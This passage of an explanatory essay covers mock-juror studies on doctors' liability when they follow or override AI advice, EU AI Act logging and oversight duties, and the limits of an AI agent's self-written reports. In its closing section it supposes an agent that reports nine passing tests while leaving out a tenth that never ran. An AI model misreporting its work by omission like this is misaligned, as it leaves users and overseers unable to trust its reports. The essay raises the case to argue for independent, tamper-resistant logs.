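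Experiments with mock jurors suggest the worry is reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient had ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability.

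Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with lay people in both countries they studied, the United States and Germany, and with 248 German doctors. The doctors matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases. The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received:

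| | US lay people, 2020 | US lay people, 2023 | German lay people | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Higher dose, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Higher dose, AI disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

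Within each pair of rows, the patient received the same dose and suffered harm, and only the AI's advice differed. In 2020, American lay people rated the doctor 1.22 points lower when the AI had disagreed with her, whichever dose she gave. By 2023 the difference had shrunk to 0.42 points. Among German doctors, the difference was 0.76 points when she gave the higher dose, but only 0.24 when she gave the standard dose, which could be chance. So when a doctor overrode the AI to give standard care, other doctors lowered their ratings little, if at all, while American lay people lowered theirs more.

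Both research teams conclude that liability law need not discourage doctors from using AI, but the same results give doctors a reason to accept advice they doubt.

The effect also appears in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 lay participants. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Nearly three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleed, compared with half when the AI had also missed it and just over 56 per cent when the case did not mention AI.

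Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Storing a tool's error rates with its advice may therefore protect hospital staff as well as inform them.

A record of independent work may help too. In a 2026 experiment by the same group, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had rejected the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75 per cent found that he had failed in his duty if he had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if he had also read it before seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The first reading in the invented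 entry could serve the same purpose. But it would add time to every scan, and according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the problem.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, thinks radiologists have too many reasons not to disagree with AI, and that patients get unnecessary tests as a result. A radiologist who orders a scan for every flag can't be accused of ignoring the software, but if only two flags in 100 are correct, she sends 98 patients for scans they don't need.

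These experiments measured what lay people and doctors thought of a fictional doctor's decision. They left out the expert testimony that jurors hear in a real trial, and they did not measure whether doctors accept more wrong advice when they know their overrides are recorded. A hospital could test this by telling a random half of its radiologists that lawyers may obtain the audit trail, then giving all of them some wrong advice on test films.

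### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the law classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs the organisation controls. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives six months as the minimum period for keeping logs.

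None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026), the rules for high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. The law firm DLA Piper lists employment, essential services and the administration of justice among the Annex III uses. The justice category covers tools for courts, so a law firm's research assistant would not normally count.

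The law leaves most of the logs' content open and sets minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Article 12 does not require even these logs to include the verifier's reasons. A diagnostic tool's log could meet the requirement without recording why a radiologist overrode the tool, which her hospital would most need to know to learn from the override. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. In the invented entry, the CT scan that settled the question came in September, just as a hospital keeping logs for the minimum period would have been free to delete the record from March.

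### Why an agent's own report is not enough

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs and searching databases, and then usually writes a summary of what it did. The model generates this summary in the same way as any other output and can leave things out, but a busy user may still treat it as the audit trail.

A report can mislead a user by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to change a payment program and test it. The agent changes the code and runs nine tests, but can't run the tenth because a file is missing. It reports that it made the change and that nine tests passed. Unless the engineer remembers that there should have been ten, she has no reason to look further.

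A log kept by the surrounding software, not by the model, would contain the failed attempt, but it would also have to be protected from tampering. Help Net Security warns that although ordinary logs capture an agent's actions well enough, a company may be unable to prove months later that nobody has altered them.

Even a complete log records only what the agent did. If a legal research agent never searched for appeal decisions, no entry in its log will point to the precedents it missed. But a lawyer who knows the field can read the list of searches and notice that an obvious one is missing, which is quicker than repeating all the research.

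An agent may take thousands of steps, and few professionals would read a log of them all. Software could compare the log with the agent's report and show the user only the failed steps that the report left out. The engineer would then see one line about the missing file. To test whether its engineers would act on that line, a company could remove a file from some of its agents' tasks and count how often the engineers catch the gap with the report alone and how often they catch it when they also have the comparison.
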